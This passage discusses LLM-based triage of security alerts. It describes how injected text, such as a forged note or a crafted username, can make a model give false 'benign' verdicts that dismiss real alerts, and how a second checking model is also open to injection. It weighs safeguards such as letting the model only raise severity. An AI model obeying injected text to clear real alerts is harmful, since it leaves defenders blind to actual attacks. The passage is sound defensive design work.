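Rechecking with a second model could take fewer resources, but that model would read the same text, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that model-based checks are themselves targets for injection. If both models accept a forged note, their agreement is not evidence that the note is true.

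An ordinary detection rule might raise an alert after forty failed logins from one address in a minute. Because it compares a count of events to a threshold, the wording of a username cannot change its result. An operator could let the model raise the severity that a rule assigns but never lower it, so that a false "benign" verdict from the model could not close an alert by itself.

SOCs adopted models largely because rules produce so many false alarms. Barring the model from downgrading any alert would leave analysts with the same workload as before, but letting it downgrade every alert would again let attackers use injected text to get real ones dismissed. A workable compromise would let the model clear all alerts except those from rules that are rarely wrong or that guard the most valuable systems. No published study appears to have measured how many false verdicts this would catch, or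 how much work it would return to analysts.
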